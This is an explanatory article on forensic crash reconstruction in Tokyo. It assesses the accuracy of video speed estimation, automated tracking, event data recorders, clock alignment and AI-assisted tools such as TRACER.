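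A person then marked where the tyres met the road at the start and end of each visible path. The estimated speed was within 2 mph (3.2 km/h) of the true speed in 228 of 269 videos (85%). The share was almost the same for the side view (84%) and the oblique view (85%).

Most error ranges were a few miles per hour either way in the side view, but some exceeded 12 mph in the oblique view. A result of 30 ± 12 mph covers 18 to 42 mph, so it could not show whether a driver had broken a 30 mph limit. Iuliani and colleagues consider these ranges too cautious because the estimates were close to the true speeds. They are probably right about these videos, but an investigator of a real crash doesn't know the true speed and would have to report the wide range.

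The 85% figure also applies only to footage good enough to measure, because the researchers left out clips in which the points of contact were not clearly visible. The 269 videos show only 14 passes by one truck, recorded many times. All the passes were at about the same speed, so the person marking the frames could have roughly guessed the answer. The researchers work for Amped Software, which sells the program they tested.

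On average, the estimates were 0.96 mph too low. The paper treats this as a minor concern because the speedometer showed only whole miles per hour. Still, the shortfall is about 3% of the true speed and was nearly the same for both camera positions. A small systematic error in the method or the reference speed seems quite possible.

The same paper includes a harder case from a 2023 exercise that the Netherlands Forensic Institute set for European laboratories. The video was sharp, at 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, and ran at 15 frames a second, but each of the two stretches of road had only five usable frames. The car's true speed was 81 km/h, so it moved about 1.5 metres between frames.

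| Frame intervals used | Distance covered | First stretch (km/h) | Second stretch (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1.5 m | 82.0 ± 26.0 | 81.8 ± 31.8 |
| 2 | About 3 m | 82.6 ± 14.1 | 84.2 ± 16.7 |
| 3 | About 4.5 m | 83.0 ± 10.3 | 84.5 ± 11.4 |
| 4 | About 6 m | 82.5 ± 8.6 | 84.4 ± 8.8 |

Even the estimates from a single interval were close to the true speed, but the researchers could not have known that from the video. If they allowed for an error of 5 milliseconds at each end, as in their other tests, timing alone would make the speed uncertain by 15%, or about ±12 km/h, over one interval and by about ±3 km/h over four.

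The paper gives the final errors as 1.01% and 1.04%, which do not match its own speeds. The estimates of 82.5 and 84.4 are 1.9% and 4.2% above 81, so the error in the second stretch was about four times as large as stated, though still well inside the range. The printed figures may be ratios with a percentage sign added by mistake, since 84.4 ÷ 81 is 1.04.

The Forensic Science Regulator, in *Regulator's notification 02-2024* (2024), reported unsatisfactory results from trained examiners in England and Wales who took proficiency tests in estimating speed from video. Some organisations stopped doing this work as a result, and at that time none met the regulator's code for it. Such tests can be deliberately difficult, so the failures do not show how often estimates in real cases are wrong. The regulator also warned about reports that give no error range, or give a very narrow or standard one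 that ignores the particular scene and footage.

The problem has persisted. The Forensic Science Regulator (2025) added requirements for speed estimates to the second version of the code, which took effect that October. The regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026) says the investigation was continuing and involved many organisations. UKAS, the national accreditation body, has announced a project to accredit laboratories for the work in its *Call for expression of Interest in the Accreditation of Testing*.

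One good way to find the error in a particular case is to repeat the drive. Hoogeboom and Alberink describe sending the same type of car along the same path, past the same camera, at several known speeds close to the estimate. The examiner measures those videos in the same way as the original, and the spread of the errors gives a 95% confidence interval. These errors include any caused by the lens, the recorder and the examiner's habits. Repeating the drive would require Tokyo's police to control traffic again, so they would probably reserve it for cases in which a few km/h could decide the charge.

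### What software can automate

Software can do most of the marking and matching. A detector trained on pictures of vehicles draws a box around each car in a frame. A tracker then matches each box to the same car's box in the next frame, usually by comparing positions and predicted movement. Other programs find the camera's position by matching its picture to a 3D model, or work out the scale from the vehicles.

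In *Efficient Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation*, Macko, Gajdošech and Kocur (2025) tested a system that estimates vehicle speed from traffic camera footage. The system calibrates the camera using the typical dimensions of vehicles and vanishing points, where parallel lines on the road seem to meet. It then draws a three-dimensional box around each car and tracks the middle of the box's lower front edge, which avoids the error from tracking a point high on the bodywork. It calculates speed from the median distance the car moves between frames.

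The best version had a median error of 0.58 km/h, and 95% of its errors were below about 2 km/h. It missed 8 to 9% of the vehicles. These speeds are more accurate than the manual results in *ForeSpeed*, but the conditions were much easier. High-quality camcorders above roads in the Czech city of Brno recorded the videos in full HD at 50 frames a second. A camera over a Tokyo shop may record a third as many frames a second from a worse angle.

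Automatic measurement is much less accurate without a calibrated camera. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Free Vehicle Speed Estimation*, used the car itself to set the scale. Their software looks for 36 points on the bodywork and wheels, such as door handles and window corners, and compares them with a drawing of a saloon car. It calculates a new homography for each frame, so it needs no measurements of the road.

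On a selection of the Brno videos, the average error was 9.7%, and 93.1% of the estimates were within 20% of the true speed. On videos from a camera at pedestrian height, the average error rose to 15.0%, and only 77.9% of the estimates were within 20%. At 50 km/h, those averages would mean errors of about 5 and 7.5 km/h.

Calibration does not explain all of the large gap between the two systems on the Brno videos. Su and colleagues counted the error in every frame, while Macko and colleagues combined a car's whole track into one speed, which cancels many random errors.

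In the drawing, a car's front and rear axles are about 3 metres apart. Japan's small *kei* cars have a wheelbase of about 2.5 metres. If the software treated that as 3 metres, it would measure 50 km/h as 60. Su and colleagues found little difference between saloons and other vehicles, so the other points on the body may reduce this error, but the Tokyo police would need to test the method on *kei* cars before using it. An investigator who knows the model of the car could also enter its real dimensions.

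A 3D road model is a better reference for measuring distance. Macko and colleagues mention that researchers had earlier built such a model from Google Street View and used it to calibrate traffic cameras, which is close to what Jiji described in Tokyo. Fujitsu's moving 3D scenes also depend on a road model prepared in advance. The company is considering using the technology with police to simulate accidents, but its description includes no error figures.

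The evidence also favours measuring distances over training a model to estimate a car's speed directly from the video. In *Intelligent CCTV for Urban Design*, Katariya, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier comparisons and concluded that geometric methods are often more accurate for fixed cameras. They are also easier to check, because an investigator can see which points the software matched and measure the distance again, which isn't possible when a model outputs only a speed.

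### How automatic tracking fails

A low median error can hide serious failures. In the test at pedestrian height, a simpler version of Su and colleagues' software had a median error of −0.9%, but 4.4% of its estimates were off by more than 50%, which pushed the average error up to 20.8%. A traffic planner can discard the worst results and still learn how fast people drive on a street, but a crash investigator may need the speed of the very car whose estimate is wrong.

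Some of the worst failures happen when the tracker switches from one vehicle to another. Suppose two cars pass close together and the tracker jumps from one to the other, which is 3 metres ahead. If the first car covered 12 metres in a second, the software will record 15 metres and report 54 km/h instead of 43.2 km/h. The track may still look smooth after the software averages it.

The mistake is easier to spot before averaging. At 15 frames a second, a jump of 3 metres between frames would require the car to go 45 metres per second faster, which no car could manage. The software can flag such jumps, and it can draw the tracked wheel positions on the original video so an officer can confirm they stay on the same car.

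People also make this mistake. The handbook warns of a case in which officers calculated the speed of a car that had passed another vehicle's dashcam, then discovered that it was not the suspect's car and had to start again. In another case, officers used several dashcams but did not compare all the videos with one another. They placed the vehicles differently for each camera, and the calculated speeds had large errors. Software could compare the videos automatically, as long as it reports disagreements instead of averaging them.

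When a parked van or a guardrail hides a car's wheels, the detector may draw its box around only the visible part of the car. The bottom of the box then falls on a door or bumper instead of the tyres, so the software places the car too far from the camera. If the wheels reappear halfway along the path, the car's estimated position jumps towards the camera. Some detectors estimate the full outline of a partly hidden car, but they infer the tyre positions, so the error range should be wider.

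Blocked views and poor footage are common problems. Katariya and colleagues measured speeds at junctions in Minneapolis from cameras that recorded between 10 and 25 frames a second. Rain, blurred pictures and bad camera angles made some of the footage unusable. The researchers had installed the cameras for the study, but they could analyse only nine of the ten sites they had planned. Police investigating a crash have to rely on cameras that shop owners have already positioned.

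The study's cameras also ran only from 7 a.m. to 6.30 p.m., so it provides little evidence about measurements made in the dark. At night, a camera may hold its shutter open for a thirtieth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres. Headlights can wash out the tyres and the road around them, so that the lamps are the only sharp points left to follow. If the software treated lamps 65 centimetres above the road as points on the road, it would overestimate the car's speed by 19% when the camera was 4 metres high.

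*Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how darkness affects tracking in a driving simulator. The tracking score starts at 100% and falls with every missed car, false detection or swapped identity. With an ordinary camera, it was 88% by day, 83% at night under street lights and 46% on an unlit highway. The 83% result is more relevant to Tokyo, where most streets are lit, but the streets in the study were simulated, and glare and rain may affect real cameras more.

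Wang and colleagues raised the score on the unlit highway to 77% by adding an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Such a sensor could help a city choosing new equipment, but it cannot improve a crash video from a conventional camera.

Tracks also tend to break up far from the camera. The *LoRFT* (2026) dataset contains footage from 22 expressway sites in Sichuan, China, at only 352 by 288 pixels. Software could follow vehicles reliably near the camera but often lost them further away, while a person could still see them. If a track ends early in a crash video, an officer should check the remaining frames before concluding that the camera did not record the vehicle's approach.

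The collision itself is especially hard to measure. Macko and colleagues' method draws its boxes on the assumption that vehicles follow a straight road, and Su and colleagues assume that a car hardly turns or slides sideways between frames. These assumptions are reasonable for the ordinary traffic in the tests but fail when a car swerves, spins or tips over, so the published accuracy figures do not apply to the moments around an impact. An investigator can still mark the wheels by hand, frame by frame, but a recorder inside the car may be the better source for the last second or two.

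## Adding data from the vehicles

A crashed car may have an event data recorder (EDR), which stores speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a crash, usually in the unit that fires the airbags. Unlike a dashcam, it has no camera, as Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) points out. Jiji's report of the Tokyo plan doesn't mention EDRs, but investigators could use them to check the speeds that the new system calculates from video.

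### What the recorder stores

Japan applies UN Regulation No. 160 (available on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database), which sets the minimum data that an EDR must collect and store. While the car is moving, the EDR keeps overwriting a short stretch of data in temporary memory. When a sudden change in speed or an airbag triggers it, the EDR saves the previous five seconds, with two readings a second for speed, accelerator and brake. During the impact, it records the change in speed 100 times a second for about a quarter of a second.

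Two readings a second give only a coarse record of braking. A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second loses 12.6 km/h between readings. If the last reading is 40 km/h and the impact came almost half a second later, the car may have hit the pedestrian at less than 30 km/h. The brake is also recorded only every half second. If it is off 1.5 seconds before the impact and on at 1.0 seconds, the driver pressed the pedal at some point in between, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that half second.

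The United States has decided to require 20 seconds of data with ten readings a second. But the road safety agency NHTSA has delayed the change, and under its *Event Data Recorders* (2026), manufacturers will phase it in from September 2028.

An EDR record also lacks a date, a time and a place. The Gulf states' standards organisation, GSO (2024), has adopted the same UN regulation, and its scope clause excludes all three, along with information about the driver. An investigator therefore has to show that a record comes from the crash in question and not from an earlier incident, such as a bump in a car park.

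If both cars have an EDR, physics offers a check. In a collision along one line, the two changes in speed are in inverse proportion to the masses:

m₁ × Δv₁ = m₂ × Δv₂

If a 1,000-kilogram *kei* car loses 24 km/h in a collision with a 1,500-kilogram saloon, the saloon should gain about 16 km/h. If the saloon's record shows a gain of only 5 km/h, one of the two records probably comes from another impact.

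### Crashes that leave no record

MLIT's *事故情報記録装置（EDR）に係る基準（UN-R160 関係）* (2021) lists triggers that include the firing of an airbag and a change in speed, forwards or sideways, of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Those thresholds suit collisions between cars, but a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 60-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h, too little to trigger a recording. The EDR may still save the data if the car has a device that fires to protect pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet. Otherwise it may save nothing, even from a fatal accident. Fatal accidents and hit-and-runs are the cases in which the MPD now closes roads.

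Draft amendments to the UN regulation, summarised by the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs, would add automatic emergency braking as a trigger. This would cover many pedestrian crashes, but countries would have to keep accepting some approvals under older versions of the regulation until September 2033.

A severe crash can also damage the EDR or cut its power before it finishes saving. A pile-up may produce more events than the EDR can store, since the rules require room for only two, or three under the later version. *Traffic accident analysis using EDR data* (2025) describes a motorway crash in which aggressive overtaking led to a series of collisions between three vehicles.

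### Wheel speed and ground speed

Cars usually calculate their speed from how fast the wheels turn. This is accurate only if the tyres don't slip and are the size set in the software.

Under hard braking, the wheels turn more slowly than the car moves, so a car travelling at 60 km/h with 15% slip records 51 km/h. If a wheel locks, its speed falls to zero while the car keeps sliding, although anti-lock brakes normally prevent this. Wheels that spin under acceleration give too high a figure. In a sideways skid, the wheels register only motion in the direction they are rolling, so a car sliding at 50 km/h at an angle of 30 degrees records about 43 km/h.

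Worn tyres have a smaller effect. A tyre whose radius has worn down from 320 to 313 millimetres makes the recorded speed about 2% too high.

The largest errors therefore come in the last second before impact, when video software also tends to lose track of the car. Earlier readings, taken while the car is rolling normally on a dry street, are much more reliable. *Verification and Complement of EDR Speed Data* compared the two sources in real collisions and found that speeds estimated from dashcam footage closely matched those in the EDR. This overall agreement is encouraging for ordinary driving, but it does not rule out a large error in a skid.

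### Japan's fitting requirement

The ministry announced on 30 September 2021 that passenger cars would have to carry an EDR. The rule covers cars with fewer than ten seats and goods vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes, but not motorcycles. The ministry first planned to extend it to every new vehicle in May 2026, but the legal text, MLIT's *道路運送車両の保安基準第2章及び第3章の規定の適用関係の整理のため必要な事項を定める告示* (2024), exempts older models until 30 June 2026.

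A 2022 amendment added the status of automatic braking, automated steering and emergency calls to the required data. A separate UN regulation covers larger vehicles, starting on later dates set out in MLIT's *大型車の事故情報計測・記録装置（EDR）について（UN-R169 関係）* (2024).

| Requirement | New models | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| EDR in cars and light goods vehicles | July 2022 (imports July 2023) | July 2026 |
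| Status of automatic braking, automated steering and emergency calls | July 2024 | July 2026 |
| EDR in buses and heavy lorries | December 2026 | December 2029 |

When the Tokyo system goes into full operation in January 2028, the rule will have applied to all new cars for only 18 months, so most cars on the road will predate it. Many of those cars have an EDR because manufacturers installed them before the law required it, but those devices don't have to store everything on the official list.

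The heavy-vehicle EDR will be more useful in one respect, because a full stop can trigger it as well as a sharp deceleration, according to MLIT's *大型車EDR(イベント・データ・レコーダー)の国連基準概要*. The impact hardly slows a lorry that hits a cyclist, but the driver normally stops. The EDR saves data from 20 seconds before the event to 10 seconds after, so if the driver carries on for several minutes before stopping, the data saved at that stop would not include the collision.

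### Putting the sources on one clock

Each source records time differently. An EDR counts seconds backwards from its trigger, a security camera's clock may be wrong by minutes, and a satellite receiver has a very accurate clock but may log a position only once a second. *Methodology for Reconciliation of Different Forms of Electronic Data*, a forensic engineering paper, describes how to join overlapping records that lack a common time stamp or recording rate by finding a point in time that appears in both.

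The conversion from one clock to another is a straight line:

T = a + b × t

Here t is the time on the first clock, T is the same moment on the second, a is the offset between them and b corrects for one clock running faster than the other. One shared event, usually the impact, determines a if the investigator assumes that b is 1. A second shared event tests that assumption. In the earlier example, where a camera recorded 14 frames a second but was read as 15, five seconds of video would appear to last 4.67 seconds. If the records were aligned at the impact, they would be a third of a second apart at the start of the video. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres in that time.

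Even if the records are matched perfectly at the impact, the timing is only as precise as the record with fewer samples per second allows. At 15 frames a second, the position of a car travelling at 50 km/h is uncertain by up to 0.9 metres.

Larger errors arise when no single camera shows everything. Suppose a shop camera films a pedestrian stepping off the kerb two seconds before the crash, but the car and the impact are out of its view. Another camera films the impact, and the investigator links the two by their clocks. The car was travelling at a steady 50 km/h when the pedestrian stepped out, so an error of half a second in the link moves it by

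13.9 m/s × 0.5 s = 6.9 metres

The error also changes the driver's apparent reaction time. Suppose the pedestrian stepped out 2.0 seconds before the impact and the EDR shows that braking began between 1.5 and 1.0 seconds before it. The driver then reacted within 0.5 to 1.0 seconds, which is quick. With the error, the pedestrian might seem to have stepped out 2.5 seconds before the impact, and the driver would appear to have taken 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to react. A prosecutor could read that as inattention, even though every speed and distance in the two records was right.

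Braking makes such an error easier to find. The investigator can plot the speed from the video next to the speed from the EDR and slide one curve along the time axis until they match. During hard braking, a shift of half a second makes the two speeds differ by 12.6 km/h. At constant speed the curves are flat and match at any offset, so the investigator needs another shared event, such as a traffic light changing or a bus passing both cameras.

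Satellite data can supply the time of day, but its speeds can hide braking, as average speeds from video do. Envista Forensics, a consultancy, warns that speeds from satellite data tend to be significantly inaccurate when the logged points are far apart.

Once the clocks agree, the EDR can also help place the car on the road. *Study on a Method for Reconstructing Pre-Crash Situations* (2024) calculates the car's path from its recorded speed and yaw rate (how fast it turns about its vertical axis). For each short time step, the software turns the car by the yaw rate multiplied by the time, then moves it forward by the speed multiplied by the time. It combines the path with dashcam video and projects it onto the road.

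The video matters because small errors in the measured turning rate add up. If the yaw sensor is off by one degree per second, the calculated direction is off by five degrees after five seconds. At 50 km/h, this puts the car's calculated position about 3 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane. Lane markings in the dashcam video would reveal the error immediately.

### The 2026 multisource study

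In *Multisource data alignment and fusion for traffic accident reconstruction*, Cui (2026) aligned EDR data, satellite positions and video in a computer simulation and applied the method to real accidents. Cui reported a speed error below 1.0 km/h and an accuracy of more than 95% for reproducing the course of the accident. The simulated car came to rest 0.3 metres from the true position.

The abstract gives these results without the number of cases or the ground truth they were checked against. The article is eight pages long, including a review of existing methods, so it can hardly describe more than a few crashes in detail. Results from a few cases with good data from three sources would be weak evidence of how well the method works when the only recording of a crash is from one blurry camera.

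The figures could mean different things depending on the ground truth used. If the EDR speed was both an input to the simulation and the value its result was checked against, an error below 1 km/h shows only that the simulation reproduced its input. The resting position has a similar weakness, because investigators often adjust friction and impact angle until the simulated car stops where the real one did. A match obtained that way doesn't show that the simulation can predict where a car will stop. The 95% is even harder to interpret, because there is no standard unit for how accurately a simulation reproduces an accident.

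Cui works for Mercedes-Benz Group China, and the paper also recommends the method for testing intelligent vehicles. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the MPD should not use them to estimate how accurate its own system will be, especially since Jiji's description includes only video, one of Cui's three sources.

### Choosing the right record

A language model can help with EDR data without calculating any speed. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Advanced Tool for Traffic Crash Analysis* on 277 American rear-end crashes from 2017 to 2022 in which the car in front was slowing down.

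The system first uses a language model to write an account of what happened from a summary of the crash and a diagram of the scene. A second model then compares that account with the EDR records, identifies which car struck which, and picks the record that belongs to the first collision. Picking the right record can be difficult because manufacturers store successive events in different orders, and one collision can produce several overlapping records.

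In 39 of the crashes, there were several EDR records that could be confused. The preprint reports 100% accuracy on these, against 92% for human researchers, and calls the result "unprecedented precision in reconstructing impact dynamics". That phrase greatly overstates the result, because the models only had to choose between existing records and label two cars. They did not measure a position, estimate a speed or determine why a driver failed to brake.

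The version of *Advanced Tool for Traffic Crash Analysis* that the engineering society SAE published in May 2026 confirms the main figures. The models were right in all 4,155 trials, but these covered only 277 crashes, each run five times on each of three models. Humans got 36 of the 39 difficult cases right (92.31%), but they were research analysts "without specialized reconstruction training", so the comparison does not show that the system beats an experienced crash investigator.

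The lead over the humans comes from only three crashes. If both sides were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same side a quarter of the time. Even with no errors in 39 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. The result for all 277 crashes is stronger, but the choice was easy in most of them.

The SAE version also describes a separate experiment on the 39 cases. The researchers held the account from the first phase constant and ran each model ten times. Accuracy was 99.7% with the full instructions and 96.5% without the structured reasoning steps. If every run counted equally, the models made about 4 errors in 1,170 runs with the full instructions and about 41 in the same number of runs without those steps.

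The ground truth was again human judgement. Two researchers labelled the cases independently and agreed on an answer, while another language model flagged possible conflicts for them to check. This is reasonable for sorting records. But the input was tidier than what a police officer has on the first day, because American investigators had already measured the scenes and drawn them to scale. Xu and colleagues' system would be most useful to the MPD as a second check that an officer has opened the right EDR record.

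### Testing a driver's account

The central question in the 2019 Ikebukuro crash was whether the car or its driver had failed. The driver, 87-year-old Kozo Iizuka, said the car had malfunctioned. Jiji Press reported in the 2026 interview with Takahashi that investigators examined the car thoroughly and found no fault. They also ruled out Iizuka's chronic illness as a cause and concluded that he had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Iizuka pleaded not guilty, but the court sentenced him to five years in prison, and the sentence became final.

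As soon as he reached the scene, Takahashi had ordered officers to collect security camera footage, and the car's dashcam had filmed it hitting the mother and child. Such footage is strong evidence of where the car went and how fast, but a view through the windscreen does not show the driver's feet.

Pedal data can distinguish between the two explanations. If a driver brakes and the car fails to respond, the brake signal should be on while the speed stays high. If the driver has confused the pedals, the brake signal should be off and the accelerator reading high as the speed rises. When the ministry was preparing its EDR rule, Jiji Press' *記録装置、新車に義務化 来年7月、事故検証しやすく* (2021) gave this use as a reason for the rule. Jiji's 2026 account of the Ikebukuro investigation mentions the dashcam and the examination of the car, but no EDR.

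An EDR would not settle such a case by itself. The accelerator reading comes from an electronic sensor, so a driver who blames the electronics can also dispute the reading. Investigators need evidence that does not depend on that sensor, such as an inspection of the pedal or security camera footage that shows whether the brake lights came on. The record also covers only five seconds, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 125 metres, and a runaway car may have started to accelerate well before the record begins. An earlier, lighter collision could help if it was hard enough to trigger its own record.

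### Driverless vehicles

Some crashes will have no driver's account to test. The MPD has decided to set up an office, provisionally named the "automated driving planning office", as early as spring 2027, the *Saitama Shimbun* reported on 9 October 2026. The office will work to prevent and investigate accidents that involve automated driving. No other police force in Japan has a unit dedicated to the subject.

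The timing fits the taxi companies' plans. GO, Waymo and Nihon Kotsu want to start a fully driverless service in Tokyo in 2027 and eventually run about 100 vehicles, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*.

A crash in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, shows why such cases need different evidence. On 29 August 2025, a bus on an automated-driving trial suddenly turned left on National Route 20 and hit a roadside tree. Three of the fifteen people on board suffered minor injuries. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government identified three technical causes: the system used old position data, it turned the steering wheel sharply, and the collision avoidance function did not activate.

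The bus's position data was 22 seconds old, according to The Machine Record's incident database entry *A Level 2 autonomous bus on a Tokyo Metropolitan Government trial*. At about 20 km/h, the bus would cover some 120 metres in that time. A 3D model and a security camera could have reproduced the swerve to within centimetres, but only the bus's internal data showed the cause.

According to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*, when another Tokyo shuttle bus hit a kerb near Shin-Kiba Station in February 2026, the metropolitan government could not at first say whether it had been in automated or manual mode. Japan has had rules on devices that record the operating state of automated driving systems since a 2019 law revision, which the National Police Agency outlined that June. Those rules probably did not apply to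 either bus, because both were running at Level 2, where a human driver must supervise throughout.

A driverless taxi records far more data than an EDR. It typically stores video from several directions, laser and radar measurements, its estimated position, a list of the objects it detected, and the path it planned to take. Investigators should keep the sensor data separate from the software's conclusions, because an error in those conclusions may have caused the crash. For example, a laser return from a pedestrian's coat is a measured element, but the software infers the label "pedestrian" and the person's speed and direction.

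The log is still the best evidence of what the software was acting on, even where it is wrong. To find out what was actually on the road, investigators need evidence independent of the vehicle, which the MPD's planned system could provide. In Hachioji, for example, a bus position calculated from security camera footage and a 3D map would not have been affected by the old position data.

The police would also depend on the operator or manufacturer, which might itself be under investigation, to extract and explain the logs. They may also have to share the evidence with the Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates accidents to find their causes. A transport ministry paper discusses having the board examine serious crashes of automated vehicles, perhaps those at Level 4 and above. If the police and the board need the same vehicle, they will have to agree on who copies its data first,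 before a restart or software update changes it.

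## Filling in what no camera recorded

Video, a road model and EDR data may not cover the whole crash. A van may block the camera's view, a stretch of road may lie between two cameras, or the car may be too old to have an EDR. If the police want a continuous reconstruction, they have to estimate the missing part.

### Several motions that fit the same evidence

Take a car that is doing a steady 50 km/h when it disappears behind a parked van. It comes back into view 1.5 seconds later, 18 metres further on, just as it hits a pedestrian. At 50 km/h it would have covered 20.8 metres in that time, so it must have slowed down, but the footage does not show when. If hard braking means slowing by 7 metres per second every second, each of these would fit:

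| What the driver may have done behind the van | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Braked hard at once for 0.3 seconds, then held a steady speed | 42 km/h |
| Slowed gently all the way | 36 km/h |
| Carried on for 0.6 seconds, then braked hard | 27 km/h |

The car reaches the same place at the same moment in each case, but it has 2.4 times as much kinetic energy at 42 km/h as at 27 km/h. The two positions and times fit all of these motions, though a few clear frames before the impact, or the brake signal from an EDR, could rule out some of them. Someone who had to guess would probably choose late, hard braking, but only because drivers in general rarely let go of the pedal once they brake for a pedestrian.

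Written evidence leaves even more to fill in. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACER* that a crash report may specify only actions such as turning, braking or running a red light, which many different paths and speeds would match. According to *Advanced Tool for Traffic Crash Analysis*, experts can reconstruct the collision itself very accurately but have more trouble with what the drivers did beforehand. Those earlier actions may leave no physical evidence like the dents and debris from the impact.

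Investigators can fill a gap in the footage with a physical simulation, a learned model constrained by the evidence, or a generated video. A simulation adds values that nobody measured, such as the grip of the road. A learned model adds patterns from other crashes. A generated video adds visible detail based on many unrelated videos.

### Physical simulation

A simulation calculates how vehicles moved from the forces on them. The simplest calculation works backwards from a skid mark. If a car slid for d metres and stopped, its speed at the start of the mark was

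v = √(2 × μ × g × d)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and μ is the coefficient of friction, which describes the tyres' grip. For a 15-metre mark and a μ of 0.7, the speed was 52 km/h. With a μ of 0.6 it was 48 km/h, and with 0.8 it was 55. Officers can test the grip of the same road later, but the result may not apply if the surface was wet at the time of the crash.

Programs such as PC-Crash work forwards. The investigator enters each vehicle's mass, speed, direction, braking and steering, and the program calculates the vehicles' motion in small steps, through the impact, until they stop. The investigator can adjust the inputs until the simulated vehicles stop where the real ones did, but different inputs can give the same result. In the skid example, a car doing 48 km/h on the poorer surface stops in the same place as a car doing 55 km/h on the better one. Running the simulation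 many times with different values at least shows how wide the range of possible inputs is.

Cui recommends simulation for complicated cases in which some electronic records are invalid but there is plenty of evidence at the scene. The evidence matters because, without marks, debris or damage to work from, a simulation only animates the investigator's assumptions.

Physics can limit the possibilities for what the driver did behind the van, but it cannot determine which one happened. If the car could not brake any harder and the driver did not accelerate, the impact speed was between 27 and 42 km/h, the two extremes in the table, and the evidence does not narrow that range further. The system could show this uncertainty by drawing both extremes, or a shaded strip of possible positions, instead of a single car on a definite path.

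### TRACER and the use of past crashes

TRACER is a program that reconstructs, without video, how vehicles moved before a crash. It works from a written summary, facts about each vehicle (such as its direction, its manoeuvre and the speed limit), a map of the lanes, the point of collision and any information on which sides of the vehicles touched.

TRACER first looks for similar past cases. Guan and colleagues turned 5,217 American crashes into a searchable database, which records the approximate length of each path, the angle of approach, the speed and the style of braking. TRACER ranks the cases by how well the vehicles and their actions match the new crash, then reranks the best matches by the shape of the road and keeps five.

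The large language model Qwen-3.5-Flash then proposes a sequence of events. It places ten points on the map for each vehicle: two for the start of the journey, three for the manoeuvre, four for the approach to the conflict and one for the collision. It also proposes a speed for each stage.

The program then checks the proposal for consistency. The language model judges whether the sequence agrees with the written account, for example whether a car that turned in the report also turns on the map. Ordinary code does the numerical checks. One of them compares the length of the path, L, with the distance D that the car would cover at the proposed speeds:

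path–speed error = |L ÷ D − 1|

If the path is 40 metres long but the speeds would carry the car 50 metres, the error is |40 ÷ 50 − 1| = 0.2. Other checks penalise a car that leaves its lane, changes speed too abruptly or reaches the collision from the wrong side.

The check identifies which vehicle and which part of its path caused the problem, and the language model repairs only that part, so a bad angle in the last few metres does not require a new route to the junction. After up to three rounds of repair, ordinary code draws a smooth path through the points and moves the vehicle along it, producing a trajectory with a position and speed for every moment.

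Guan and colleagues tested TRACER on 1,000 American crashes that were not in its memory. They measured the average distance between the reconstructed and reference positions, and the average difference between the reconstructed speeds and the speeds EDRs recorded. They also counted how often the reconstructed vehicles collided, and how often they made contact on the surfaces given in the report.

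| Method | Position error | Speed error | Vehicles collide | Correct surfaces touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER | 4.54 m | 4.92 m/s (18 km/h) | 88% | 57% |
| Physically Grounded TAR, an earlier method by some of the same researchers | 4.98 m | 6.84 m/s (25 km/h) | 86% | 56% |
| STGCN, a neural network for traffic forecasting | 12.15 m | 4.82 m/s (17 km/h) | 20% | 29% |
| PC-Crash | 6.29 m | 9.53 m/s (34 km/h) | 98% | 9% |
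| Momentum and energy simulation | 6.09 m | 13.81 m/s (50 km/h) | 100% | 18% |

TRACER had the smallest position error, but STGCN had a slightly lower speed error. An average error of 18 km/h is too large to show whether a driver broke a 50 km/h limit. The position error is wider than a traffic lane, and in about one case in eight the reconstructed vehicles never touched. These results show how much uncertainty remains when a program has a report, measurements and a map but no footage. They do not predict the accuracy of the Tokyo system, which would have video.

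The poor results for PC-Crash are no reason for investigators to abandon it. The researchers presumably ran it automatically, whereas an expert would adjust each case to fit the tyre marks and the vehicles' final positions. Both simulations also forced the vehicles to meet at a common point, which explains why nearly all the vehicles collided.

The published collision rates also cast doubt on the report by Guan and colleagues that every method faced the same 1,000 cases. For ten of the eleven rival methods, the rate matches a whole number of collisions out of 66, such as 13 for STGCN and 65 for PC-Crash. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless those methods had only 66 collisions to reproduce. TRACER's rate does not fit this pattern, so its test probably covered a different set. The tiny difference in speed error between TRACER and STGCN therefore means little.

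Further tests showed that TRACER's accuracy depended much more on the past crash cases than on the checks and repairs. Without the past cases, the speed error rose from 18 to 25 km/h and the position error from 4.5 to 6.1 metres. Without the checks and repairs, the speed error rose by less than 1 km/h and the position error by 30 centimetres.

This is reasonable for estimating how people typically drive but awkward in a criminal case. Using similar crashes reduces the average error because most drivers behave much like other drivers, but the police are often most interested in those who did not. If the drivers in the five retrieved cases were doing about 50 km/h and the suspect was doing 80, the estimate will probably be too low. It could be too high for a careful driver on a road where others speed. Guan and colleagues call the past cases a weak influence and leave the final result to the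 evidence in the current case. However, the written evidence often contains little about speed, so even a weak influence can determine the speed estimate.

TRACER's output is also hard to classify. The language model proposes points and speeds that may not be in any record, so they start out as generated elements. The checks then remove proposals that conflict with the map or the report. The remaining proposals are consistent with the evidence, but they may still be wrong, since all three motions behind the van were also consistent with the evidence.

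TRACER's mistakes can look convincing. When one vehicle was involved in several collisions, the software smoothed over the sudden changes in motion between them. In another case, a car started in an open area between two patches of grass. TRACER did not recognise the edges of this area as road boundaries and put the car in the same lane as the other vehicle. The rest of the reconstruction followed from that error.

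Guan and colleagues intend TRACER to assist experts, not to assess liability by itself. They leave calculating an uncertainty range to future work, though this is probably the most important missing feature for a police force.

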